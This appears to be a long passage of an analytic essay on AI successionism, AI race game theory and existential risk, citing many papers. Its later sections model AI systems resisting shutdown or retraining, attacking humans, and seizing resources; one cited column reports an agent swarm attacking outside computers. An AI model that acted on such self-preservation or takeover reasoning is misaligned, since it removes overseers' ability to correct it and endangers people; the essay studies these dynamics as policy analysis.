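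Some curiosity comes with almost any goal. Alexander observes that even a paperclip maximiser would study physics, because physics helps it build better paperclip machines. Art may be less likely to survive. If people make art mainly to show off their abilities, AI systems with a different sense of individuality might have no reason to make any. He suspects that music is a by-product of other features of the human brain. An AI optimised solely for one goal could lose all of this. A useful test would therefore be whether the machines investigate anything that brings them no advantage.

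The contented copies divide people more than the other two cases. *Morally valuable post-human futures?* describes effective altruists who rate various post-human futures as highly positive, including hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible). Someone who values only pleasure should be happy with a billion contented copies and might prefer them to us, while someone who values discovery or friendship would think most of the future had been wasted. Both could call themselves successionists, but they would disagree about which machines count as a failure.

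### Passing some tests and failing others

It makes a large difference whether a successor needs to pass all the tests or gets partial credit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has an 80% chance of passing each of the five. If it must pass them all, and the results are independent, the chance of a valuable future is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

If each test passed is instead worth a fifth of the total, the expected value is 80% of the best possible.

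The results probably aren't independent. For example, machines that care about each other may be more likely to be varied individuals. If passing one test always meant passing the rest, the all-or-nothing figure would also be 80%. So two people who agree on the probability of passing each test could still differ by more than a factor of two on the probability of passing them all.

The three cases suggest that some tests are closer to necessary than others. Alexander's optimistic story without consciousness would be little different from the unconscious economy, whereas without growth it would describe a settled civilisation that many people would be glad to have as a successor. Partial credit seems right for growth and perhaps for art, but wrong for consciousness unless one thinks, as some people do, that satisfying a preference is good even when nobody feels the satisfaction.

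### The case against favouring humans

Some utilitarians think this worry favours humans without justification. They argue that an asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind, so the loss would include every good thing that might have happened later. An AI that replaced humanity would leave other agents, perhaps many more of them, and their lives might go well. Anyone who considers the two disasters equally bad must also argue that the AI's future would be worth very little.

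Impartial ethics doesn't supply that argument automatically. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by adding up everyone's welfare, and it gives no bonus to welfare that happens to be human. If pleasure is what counts, a conscious AI's pleasure counts as much as ours. If getting what one wants is what counts, an AI might matter even without being conscious. AI systems could also become extremely numerous, and the total grows with the number of lives worth living. (Some utilitarians go on to favour faster development for this reason.)

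The usual reasons for preferring human values then look weaker. AI systems might have strange interests, but those interests could still be worthwhile, and even richer than ours. Humans might be kinder, but they also built factory farms. People often lose a moral argument without changing what they do, so expecting humanity to eventually settle on ideal values may be wishful. In the long run, economic pressure might matter more than the values of whoever is in charge. Preserving the human species in the abstract is also different from caring about the people who are alive now.

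This argument succeeds against the claim that human extinction by AI must be a total loss. Many thoughtful people would value the future in Alexander's optimistic story, even though humans don't control it. But someone with no automatic preference for humans can still prefer them to paperclip maximisers, or to an economy with nobody in it. The utilitarian still has to ask which machines are likely to replace us, and the fact that *some* machines would be as good as people doesn't answer that.

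### Replies from rights and from human attachment

Alexander has a further objection that would apply even if the machines passed every test. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, but he bets that even Page would side with humanity if we found a way to defeat them. Alexander's explanation is that the aliens would be violating basic rights to life, liberty and property. He would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that didn't want to replace us by force.

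A strict utilitarian can reply that rights matter only through their effects. Even on that view, an AI that killed eight billion people for their resources would have failed to care for others at its first real opportunity, so a successionist should be less confident that it would treat other machines well.

*How to prevent the coming inhuman future* defends human survival more directly. It argues that keeping humanity human is the most ignored of the obvious long-term goals, and that the average person would certainly care about it. This won't persuade successionists, who have already considered that attachment and set it aside, but it does affect who is entitled to decide. A few people at AI companies would be choosing for billions who want their children and grandchildren to have a future.

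Supporters of succession also face a charge of inconsistency. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports Page's view that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and quotes Faggella, who told the *Wall Street Journal* that opposable thumbs will not remain the seat of all moral value until the heat death of the universe. The article objects that such people treat humanity as an expendable stepping stone while assuming that humans and other conscious beings have an important role in the universe. The objection seems mistaken against Faggella, because someone can think that minds matter enormously and that the human species is only one way of having them. It works better against Page's phrase, because a next step can be natural without being desirable.

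### Finding out before handing over

The best reply to the utilitarian case is that nobody knows whether AI systems would be conscious, and human extinction can't be undone if they turn out not to be. This reply doesn't require any special regard for humans.

This matters even to someone who would welcome conscious successors. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the machines would be conscious. A future run by conscious machines is worth 100 points, a future run by unconscious ones is worth nothing, and a human future is worth 60. If the delay needed to learn whether the machines would be conscious reduces the value by 5 points, the choices compare as follows.

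| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Hand over now | 50 |
| Never hand over | 60 |
| Find out first, then decide | 75 |

Waiting to find out whether the machines are conscious is worth 75, the average of 95 if they are and 55 if they aren't, with both cases equally likely. It stays the best choice unless the delay lowers its value by more than 20 points. All the numbers are invented and favour the machines quite heavily, but waiting still comes out ahead because it avoids a universe with no conscious beings left in it.

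The example assumes that research can answer the question, which is a real weakness in the argument. If scientists learned nothing about machine consciousness during a century of delay, a successionist would still have to choose between handing over control without knowing whether the machines are conscious and keeping humans in charge. But little in the current state of the field suggests that a few more years of research would be useless.

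Another objection is that all large changes are partly irreversible. A rule of waiting for more information might have required postponing the industrial revolution and much moral progress. The industrial revolution did great harm in places, but the people who lived through it could pass factory laws and clean up rivers. If AI replaced humanity and the machines were unconscious, nobody would be left to regret it. This difference supports delaying an irreversible handover, but it doesn't by itself support delaying useful AI that leaves people able to change their minds.

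### Energy use as the measure

Effective accelerationism seems to avoid all these tests. If growth in energy use is itself the measure of success, it is enough to track how much energy machines use, and nobody has to decide whether they are conscious or curious.

E/acc can count an ordinary dead planet as a waste, because the sun warms its rock but nothing there captures the energy in order to grow. A planet covered in solar panels and automatic factories that make more solar panels, with no life or awareness anywhere, is a harder case. It would use an enormous amount of energy, so by the energy measure alone it would rank above a smaller civilisation full of people or happy machines.

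Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight, and humanity uses about 20 trillion watts. The panel-covered planet could therefore use several thousand times as much energy as we do and have nobody on it. Growth on one planet also can't last long. If energy use doubled every year, matching the fastest economic growth in Binder's model of an automated economy, it would equal all of that sunlight in about thirteen years. After that, the machines would have to expand into space to keep passing the only test that counted.

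A defender of e/acc could call the sterile planet a success. This is consistent, but it gives up almost everything that makes people enthusiastic about progress. The defender could instead treat energy use as a rough sign of flourishing. It has been a decent sign in human history, because people who captured more energy mostly used it for things that people wanted. The sterile planet has no such people, so energy use is no longer a reliable sign in the case we need to judge.

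The defender could say that intelligence matters as well as energy. Jezos and bayeslord write about preserving life and intelligence, so this is probably closest to what they mean. But a paperclip maximiser would be extremely intelligent. To exclude it, the defender would have to specify what the intelligence should be like or what it should be for, which brings back the tests that the energy measure was supposed to avoid.

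### What a race would select for

A hopeful successionist can point out that AI may pass some of the tests without anyone planning it. Developers train models on human writing, so they start closer to human interests than an AI built from scratch would. An agent that repeats itself endlessly, or cheats on its own measure of success, is a bad product, so companies have a reason to build in something like boredom and something like honesty. Useful agents also need to explore and learn. These are decent reasons to doubt that the first very capable AI would be a paperclip maximiser.

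Market incentives are much less reassuring about an economy of unconscious machines, because every machine in it would be a good product. Customers pay for a model that finishes the work and pay nothing extra for one that has experiences. A model that clearly had experiences might be a nuisance to its owner, since people would start asking about its rights. Competition for speed and usefulness therefore puts no steady pressure on developers to produce the qualities that would make a successor worth having, and it could accidentally remove some of them if they slowed a system down.

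Alexander doubts that people will merge with AI by default and so become the successors themselves. He argues that people have never merged with their tools, and that rewiring every part of a brain is far harder than putting a calculator in one. He also thinks a merged being would soon fall behind pure AI. For about ten years after Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs alone, but the human no longer adds anything. Chess is a narrow comparison because it has only one measure of success. A merged being could be more worth having than a pure AI despite being less capable, but it would still lose a race for capability.

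*Against Racing to AGI* offers a successionist another reason to dislike the race, arguing that racing undermines the prospects for effective technical safety research. A developer who can't reliably choose an AI's goals can't reliably choose a curious or caring successor either. Alexander similarly expects that the kind of AI to which he would comfortably cede the future won't appear by default, and that making one takes the same sort of work as making an AI that people could trust with decisions about humanity's fate.

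The worthless outcomes may also be a larger part of the successionist's risk than mutual loss. Let $m$ be the chance of mutual loss, $r$ the chance that only machines survive, and $w$ the chance that those machines would be worthless. If every other future is acceptable, the chance of losing everything is

$$m + r \times w$$

With an invented 1% for $m$, 20% for $r$ and 50% for $w$, the total is 11%, and ten of the 11 points come from worthless machines. If a rule that slowed the race gave researchers enough time to cut $w$ to 40%, the total would fall to 9%. By the reasoning in the earlier example, the rule would be worthwhile if it otherwise reduced the value of the future by less than about 2.2%.

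Successionists who care which machines inherit therefore have a reason to oppose a race that selects for speed. They would still reject a permanent ban, which would leave humanity without the heirs they want. They also could not simply ask for a law requiring every advanced AI to be conscious, because inspectors would have no way to check. More realistically, they could ask for time to do the research, with no irreversible transfer of control in the meantime.

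Faggella, whose term "worthy successor" names what these people hope for, treats the matter as political as well as philosophical. In *Introducing ‘The Trajectory’*, he presents his podcast and newsletter as an inquiry into who holds power over AGI, what their incentives are and what kind of post-human future to aim for. The podcast's series on AGI governance opened with *Keeping a Pulse on AGI's Takeoff*, an interview with Sébastien Krier. A London Futurists episode that links to Faggella's essays describes a coming "political singularity", when the public realises that the most important political question is whether to create an AI with godlike powers, and under what conditions.

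The clearest indication of Faggella's view on international governance comes from Emerj, the firm where he is head of research. Its paper *The SDGs of Strong Artificial Intelligence* starts from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, such as ending poverty and hunger. It argues that people find it hard to agree on a utopia but fairly easy to agree on what a better world would look like, and that the UN goals give governments and charities common reference points. Those goals don't help humanity decide which futures to move towards as the human condition changes. This suggests sympathy for international agreement about where AI should lead, which is much weaker than support for a particular treaty or regulator. A government could sincerely endorse such a goal and still keep racing to develop AI, for fear that its rivals would do so first.

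## Why competitors may choose a course by which all of them lose

A developer may race even if it knows that racing makes catastrophe more likely and fears catastrophe as much as anyone does. Its own caution would remove only part of the danger, because its rivals may still be reckless, and it could lose the whole prize by being cautious. If every developer reasons this way, together they can create a risk that none of them would have chosen. Premise 3 of the argument for regulation depends on this possibility. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps determine when this can happen.

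### Two developers and one prize

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100. If both are careful, the chance of a catastrophe is 5%. It rises to 25% if one of them races and to 40% if both do. If no catastrophe occurs, developers who make the same choice are equally likely to win, while a lone racer wins 90% of the time.

Suppose also that a catastrophe costs each developer 60. When both are careful, each expects

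$$0.95 \times 50 - 0.05 \times 60 = 44.5$$

A developer that races against a careful rival has an expected payoff of $0.75 \times 90 - 0.25 \times 60 = 52.5$. The table shows one developer's expected payoff in every case, along with the corresponding payoffs if a catastrophe causes a loss of 200.

| Developer | Rival | Catastrophe costs 60 | Catastrophe costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 44.5 | 37.5 |
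| Races | Careful | 52.5 | 17.5 |
| Careful | Races | −7.5 | −42.5 |
| Races | Races | 6 | −50 |

If a catastrophe means a loss of 60 for each developer, racing is better whatever the rival does. Both developers therefore race, and each expects a payoff of 6, when it could have expected 44.5 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither developer has miscalculated, yet the chance of catastrophe is eight times what it would be if both were careful. If the loss is 200 instead, caution is better whatever the rival does.

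Between these cases, at costs from 100 to 150 with these numbers, the best choice depends on what the rival does. At a cost of 125, a developer gets 41.25 from caution and 36.25 from racing if its rival is careful. If the rival races, the developer gets −23.75 from caution and −20 from racing. Two developers will therefore race unless they trust each other to be careful.

Even if a catastrophe would be as bad as in the last column of the table, an accelerationist can't count on self-interest to make developers careful without a law, because each developer weighs only its own loss. A company that stands to lose 60 will race even if the rest of the world stands to lose thousands. A column in The New Indian Express makes a similar point about the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked outside computers in the summer of 2026. The victims weren't OpenAI's customers, so they couldn't respond by taking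 their business elsewhere.

It also matters how much a competitor minds losing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. Similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. In the example, if catastrophe is still valued at −200 but losing the race is valued at −60 instead of 0, racing against a careful rival is worth 13 and caution 9. Against a rival that races, racing is worth −68 and caution −83. Both sides therefore race again, even though the loss from catastrophe is twice the value of the prize.

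### Who the racers think would survive

In these calculations, the loss from a catastrophe is the developer's own estimate, which depends on what the developer thinks would survive. Suppose a catastrophe would kill everyone, and a successionist puts the loss at 200 if nothing worthwhile survives and at zero if worthy machines do. If the successionist sees a 30% chance that nothing worthwhile would survive, the expected loss is 60 and racing is the best choice. If the chance is 80%, the expected loss is 160 and caution is best. Somebody who cares only about people would put the loss at 200 in both cases.

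The belief that machines would inherit the world therefore makes human extinction seem less bad. It no longer does so if the machines might also perish, or if those that survived might be worthless. While machines still depend on human labour, the belief should do almost nothing to make extinction seem less bad, and a successionist has almost as much reason as a humanist to avoid the race.

One competitor's discount can also affect the others. In the range where the best choice depends on trust, a developer that would rather be careful will race if it believes its rival's leaders care little whether humans or machines win.

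Greater fear doesn't always produce greater caution, though. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap", in which each competitor believes its own safety work is better than its rival's. Let $V$ be the value of the prize, $I$ the investment needed to win it, and $D$ the damage from a disaster. Let $\pi_{self}$ and $\pi_{rival}$ be the chances that one's own AI and the rival's AI would turn out safe. If one of the two is going to build the AI, the gain from being first is

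$$\pi_{self}V - I + D(\pi_{self} - \pi_{rival})$$

Suppose $V$ is 100, $I$ is 10, and a competitor thinks its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80% chance. Getting there first is worth 90 if a disaster would do damage of 100, and 180 if it would do damage of 1,000. The competitor has more reason to race when the disaster would be worse, because racing now looks like a way to prevent it.

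Both competitors can believe this about themselves, but at least one must be wrong. The trap also depends on the assumption that somebody will build the AI soon whatever happens. If both could stop or slow down, a larger $D$ would give them more reason to do so. Warning developers about mutual loss without offering them a way to slow down together may therefore make the race worse.

### More teams and more information

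*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between $n$ teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ anywhere from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The highest-scoring team builds the first AI, which works with probability equal to that team's $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

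A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 in a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Consider teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and each extra win is worth $se$ more than letting a rival win. But the team would have won anyway $1/n$ of the time, and those wins are now riskier, which costs $\varepsilon/n$. The gain and the cost balance when

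$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

The chance of disaster is $1 - \mu/(en)$, or zero if $\mu$ is at least $en$. Disaster is more likely when there are more teams or more enmity between them. A larger $\mu$ makes it less likely, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners.

The other results are less intuitive. The next table applies the paper's formulas to teams with maximum enmity and $\mu = 2$.

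| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information does harm because it lets teams see when cutting corners will help them win. When every team's capability is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. With a large lead it can take precautions and still win, but if the second team is close behind, the leader has to drop nearly all its precautions to stay in front. Teams that know nothing about capability can't tell whether they are in a close race.

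There are exceptions. If teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take large risks. Once capability matters enough, adding more teams reduces the danger because a weak team is less likely to win. When enmity and $\mu$ are both low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Reducing enmity helps in every version. With two teams and $\mu = 2$, halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 42% to 23% when capabilities are public.

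The model doesn't justify governments keeping everything secret, because it concerns knowledge of capability, and an agreement to be careful requires knowledge of precautions. Armstrong and his co-authors themselves warn that secrecy can hinder trust. Developers also now publish many of their results, so complete ignorance is unrealistic. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) makes a more realistic assumption. In its model of a race over time, rivals learn about a firm's internal systems only after a delay, when the firm deploys them.

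### When a state would rather pause

Armstrong and colleagues count a disaster as no worse than a hated rival's success, which is a strange assumption when the disaster is extinction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows a disaster to be much worse. This preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it comes mainly from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The institute isn't a neutral party, because it has publicly called for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe and the public supports it.

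Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, while one that pauses and still wins has no such risk. The researchers base the 15% loosely on expert surveys. The states' choices depend on the capability gap between them, the winner's advantage $W$, the harm $C$ from losing control, and technological uncertainty $\sigma$. At $W = 1$ the winner takes everything. A safe win is worth 1, so a $C$ of 5 means that losing control is five times as bad as winning safely is good.

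The model has four regimes:

- **Preemption:** both states race.
- **Trust:** each state will pause if the other does and race if the other races.
- **Subversion:** the leading state pauses and the laggard races.
- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause.

The boundaries come from two thresholds. A state does best to pause alongside a pausing rival if

$$C \geq \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1 - e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)q - 1$$

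where $s$ is 0.85, the chance that a racing winner stays in control, and $q$ is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. The threshold for pausing even though the rival races is higher, because a lone pauser will probably lose. For two equally capable states, the formulas give these values.

| Conditions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
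| Winner takes all, low uncertainty ($\sigma = 0.1$) | $C$ of 1.6 or more | $C$ of 8.9 or more |
| Smaller winner's advantage ($W = 0.7$), low uncertainty | $C$ of 0.8 or more | $C$ of 5.9 or more |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty ($\sigma = 0.2$) | $C$ of 0.8 or more | $C$ of 2.2 or more |

In the first row, two equal states are in Preemption when $C$ is below 1.6, in Trust when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony when it is above 8.9. Trust corresponds to the middle range of the two-developer example. A government that took extinction seriously would probably put $C$ well above 1.6, so a mutual pause could suit both sides, but only if each believed the other would keep to it.

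Subversion happens only when one state is clearly ahead. With a gap of 0.2, winner-take-all stakes and low uncertainty, the leader pauses once $C$ reaches about 1.4, whatever the laggard does. The laggard keeps racing until $C$ reaches about 3.6, because it would almost certainly lose a careful contest and so gives up little by gambling.

People seem to feel this temptation too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants played rival companies competing to finish with the most development steps. They chose safe or unsafe development in each of about ten rounds, and falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. The players were risking a payment rather than their lives, so this is only weak evidence about how governments would behave.

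The New Indian Express column applies the four regimes to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei asks American developers to slow down while export controls keep advanced chips from China. The column objects that this is Subversion, and that the laggard will stop only when it fears catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. The formulas support this objection, because widening the gap raises the laggard's threshold for pausing.

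Chip controls wouldn't persuade the laggard to stop, but in this model they would make its racing much less dangerous by widening the gap between it and the leader. With a gap of 0.2, a laggard racing against a pausing leader wins about 38% of the time, which makes the chance of catastrophe nearly 6%. With a gap of 0.5, the laggard wins about 3% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is under half a percent.

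"Pause" is slightly misleading, because two pausing states still compete and one of them still wins superintelligence safely. Such a pause is closer to pacing than to a permanent ban, which should make the result more attractive to accelerationists. However, the model doesn't count any harm from delay, which Andreessen thinks causes deaths. Including that harm would raise every threshold. The model also treats each state as a single rational actor playing once, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a government facing an election may prefer short-term gains to the country's long-term interests.

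They think the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which 28 countries signed later that year. I doubt these signatures are much evidence of what the leaders who would have to pause now think. In September 2026, according to the New Indian Express column, President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." The first remark implies a low $C$, and the second implies a $W$ close to its maximum.

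### Humans and machines as rivals

AI systems could eventually become competitors too. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model a conflict between humanity and AI systems whose goals differ from ours. The AI systems in their model reason strategically and have some chance of escaping human control, but they are not certain to win a fight.

Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property, so a company whose AI shares 40% of its goals can replace it with one that shares 80%, and would gain by doing so. The AI has a reason to resist, because being switched off or retrained would prevent it from reaching its goals. The company keeps the benefit of shutting the AI down, while anyone who might side with the company faces the AI's retaliation.

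Salib and Goldstein define an attack as anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, including shutting the AI down or killing people. They choose payoffs to illustrate the structure.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and the total falls from 6,000 to 2,000. Both do worse than they would have in peace, though this isn't necessarily mutual loss, since one side might survive and take what remains.

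The table fits a later period better than the present one. If an AI killed the people who maintained its hardware now, its processors would fail over the next few years, so a payoff of 5,000 seems too high. Until machines are self-sufficient, an AI could gain only from an attack that kept people working under its control. Humans, by contrast, might want to strike early, while the AI is still weak, and an AI that expected this would have less reason to wait.

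Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects its owner to shut it down. A legal right not to be shut down helps somewhat. In Salib and Goldstein's version, humans still make the AI work mostly for them, but they treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 from obeying, compared with 1,000 from fighting. Humans get 3,500. This arrangement is fragile. If a successful one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans couldn't give the AI the 1,000 it needs and still keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. Humans also give up something every day by honoring the right, so the AI would have reason to expect them to withdraw it.

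Their remedy is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. An AI might invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked, and a court could order either side to pay damages if it broke the deal. Without property rights, anyone could take the AI's earnings, and people could threaten to destroy it to get better terms if it had no right to sue.

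No court could enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, because no court would be left, but courts can enforce small deals, and the gains from those deals add up. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 exchanges each has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have seized by attacking. Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade discourages violence among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis who traded Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace.

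### Why contracts might not keep the peace

The figure of 1,667 exchanges assumes that gains far in the future count as much as gains today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would in general just mean that more exchanges were needed. That is true only if the discounting is very mild. If each exchange is worth a fraction $\delta$ of the one before, the total cannot exceed $3/(1-\delta)$, which is more than 5,000 only if the value falls by less than 0.06% per exchange. An AI that expected to become much stronger soon, or to lose its rights at the next election, might discount the future more than that. Its choice depends on how much trade brings in compared with what an attack would seize.

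Even if trade is worth more, both sides may still attack, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack as well. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, a chance of one in six is enough. Salib and Goldstein accept that their remedy leaves this problem of trust, but argue that changing the law would help by signalling that humans intended to cooperate.

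The AI must also still have something to gain from people. Salib and Goldstein give the example of an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers and which is better than humans at every task. It might still pay humans to maintain its servers, because steering repair robots would use computing time it could spend on primes. This reasoning holds if the AI is short of chips, which humans don't need. If it is short of energy, which they do need, it would do better to take the power stations and let people starve. An AI strong enough to win a war while losing almost nothing would also have little reason to trade.

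Rights could also let AI systems become rich enough to buy weapons they had lacked. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights only on the condition that AI systems not use their wealth to gain the ability to harm people. They would also deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They think AI rights would prevent more conflicts than they caused, but nobody has built the systems they are judging. Under their scheme, a government would have to decide in advance how powerful an AI could safely become, and then prevent it from exceeding that limit.

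The proposal divides accelerationists. Successionists might welcome AI systems that own property and pursue their own aims, but not the limits on self-improvement. An investor hoping for human abundance would see the company he had financed lose full ownership of its product.

### Deregulation as another kind of race

Governments can compete by removing rules as well as by building AI. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He thinks the three promises made for this sacrifice are all false.

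Abiri disputes three supposed benefits of deregulation. The first is a lasting lead. He argues that AI capabilities spread too quickly for that, and notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The second is faster innovation, but he argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. The third is national security. He thinks deregulation weakens it by making AI-driven disinformation easier in the near term and biological weapons easier to obtain later on. In the long term, he expects countries to deploy systems they can't control.

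The third point is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on which country is ahead. If one country relaxes its screening of orders for synthetic DNA, an engineered disease could spread to every other country. The evidence for the second point, that good rules speed up innovation, is thinner. Much of the research Abiri draws on concerns environmental rules, and one review he cites found that their effects on competitiveness were generally small. This suggests the weaker claim that good rules may do little harm to competitiveness.

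Abiri's first point can also be used against him. If a lead lasts only a few months, a rule that delays the leader by a few months could give that lead away. That wouldn't matter much in an ordinary market, where the follower catches up again. It could matter enormously if the first country to build superintelligence gained a decisive and permanent advantage. Abiri's argument is therefore strongest if being first brings no such advantage, but many of the people who want to race think it does.

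Abiri concludes that "the only way to win this game is not to play". But one country can't end the competition by withdrawing from it. In the two-developer example, when catastrophe means a loss of 60 and the rival is racing, a developer that switches to caution lowers its expected payoff from 6 to −7.5. The risk of catastrophe falls from 40% to 25%, but the rival collects most of the benefit. Critics of a moratorium expect China to behave like this rival. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute cited as evidence an announcement by the head of Alibaba of a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

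In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) argues that China would probably slow down if the United States did. Hyams is on the board of a political fund that supports AI guardrails. He notes that Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and that much of their progress comes from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy. China would then likely struggle to keep up its present pace, but that doesn't mean it would choose to slow down. Hyams also points to China's strict controls on AI, but a government can control what chatbots say to its citizens and still race to build more capable ones.

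So nobody can count on reciprocity, and how much this matters depends on how much harm a catastrophe would do. If the harm is above 150 in the example, a developer should be careful even if its rival never is. Between 100 and 150, it should promise to be careful if its rival is too, and it needs a way to check that its rival is. Below 100, a promise isn't enough, because each side would gain by breaking it, so there has to be a penalty for cheating. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that some researchers have suggested the United States and China could sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. That might work, though it would add a new way for a conflict to start.

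Caution is also all or nothing in the example, whereas most rules are much milder. Suppose both sides are racing, catastrophe counts as a loss of 60, and one country adopts a rule that lowers the total risk from 40% to 35% while cutting its own chance of winning from 50% to 45%. Its expected payoff rises from 6 to 8.25, even though its rival has done nothing. The rule would still be worth adopting if it cut the country's chance of winning to 42%. The rival gains more, going from 6 to 14.75, which may be politically infuriating but isn't a reason to reject the rule.

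## Whether faster progress raises or lowers the total risk

Slowing AI could make people less safe. While they wait for a safer version, they still face nuclear war, engineered disease and other dangers that could end civilisation, and advanced AI might help to remove those dangers. An accelerationist could therefore accept that AI might kill everyone and still argue that going faster gives humanity a better chance. To test that argument, we need a way to add up different kinds of danger.

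### The danger of waiting

Let the hazard rate $\delta_t$ be the chance per year, at time $t$, of a catastrophe that ends humanity. The chance of surviving for $T$ years is

$$S = e^{-\int_0^T \delta_t\,dt}$$

A hazard of 0.2% a year adds up to 0.2 over a century, which gives a survival chance of $e^{-0.2}$, or 81.9%.

State risk is danger that accumulates with each year spent in a condition, such as a world full of nuclear weapons. Transition risk is danger incurred once, in passing through a change such as the arrival of superintelligence. If people live with a state risk of $h$ a year for $T$ years and then face a transition risk of $p$,

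$$S = e^{-hT}(1-p)$$

With a background hazard of 0.2% a year for 100 years, followed by a 10% transition risk, the chance of survival is 73.7%. Halving the wait to 50 years but raising the transition risk to 20% gives 72.4%, which is slightly worse. The shorter wait improves the chance of survival only if the transition risk stays below about 18.6%. The calculation assumes that the danger ends after the transition. If some danger remained, an earlier transition would improve the chance of survival by less.

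*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a 2021 post by Binder, studies the same trade-off. It is best to keep waiting as long as another year raises the chance of a safe transition by a larger percentage than the background hazard reduces the chance of survival. In the post's example, a five-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the transition risk from 10% to 9.1%, which seems achievable if safety research is making any progress. But if the background hazard were 2% a year, the same delay would have to cut the transition risk to about 0.5%.

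The risk of extinction from natural disasters is too small to justify much hurry. One estimate puts it below one in 870,000 a year, so fifty more years of exposure would add less than a hundredth of a percentage point to the total risk. Delay would add much more only if human-made dangers are large. Those may include dangers from weaker AI systems already in use, which would continue during a pause.

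### Passing quickly through dangerous stages

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give the most careful formal argument for speed. They first suppose that the hazard depends only on the level of technology, $A$. If technology keeps advancing, it passes through each level once, so they can add up the danger level by level instead of year by year:

$$X = \int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt = \int_{A_0}^\infty \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA$$

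Here $X$ is the accumulated hazard, $\dot A$ is the speed of technological progress, and the chance of long-term survival is $e^{-X}$. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level of technology. If a period when engineered diseases outpace vaccines has a hazard of 0.5% a year and lasts forty years, it adds 0.2 to $X$. At double speed it adds 0.1. People living through the acceleration might see the annual danger rise, even though the total risk would be lower than without it.

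This works only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero fast enough to keep $X$ finite. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain eventually, and going faster can't make it more likely. Stopping for ever is the worst choice, because a civilisation that stagnated at a hazard of 0.2% a year would have only an even chance of lasting about 350 years. The model is therefore a good argument against a permanent ban on technological progress, but a weaker one against pacing, because a slower civilisation would still get through the dangerous stage.

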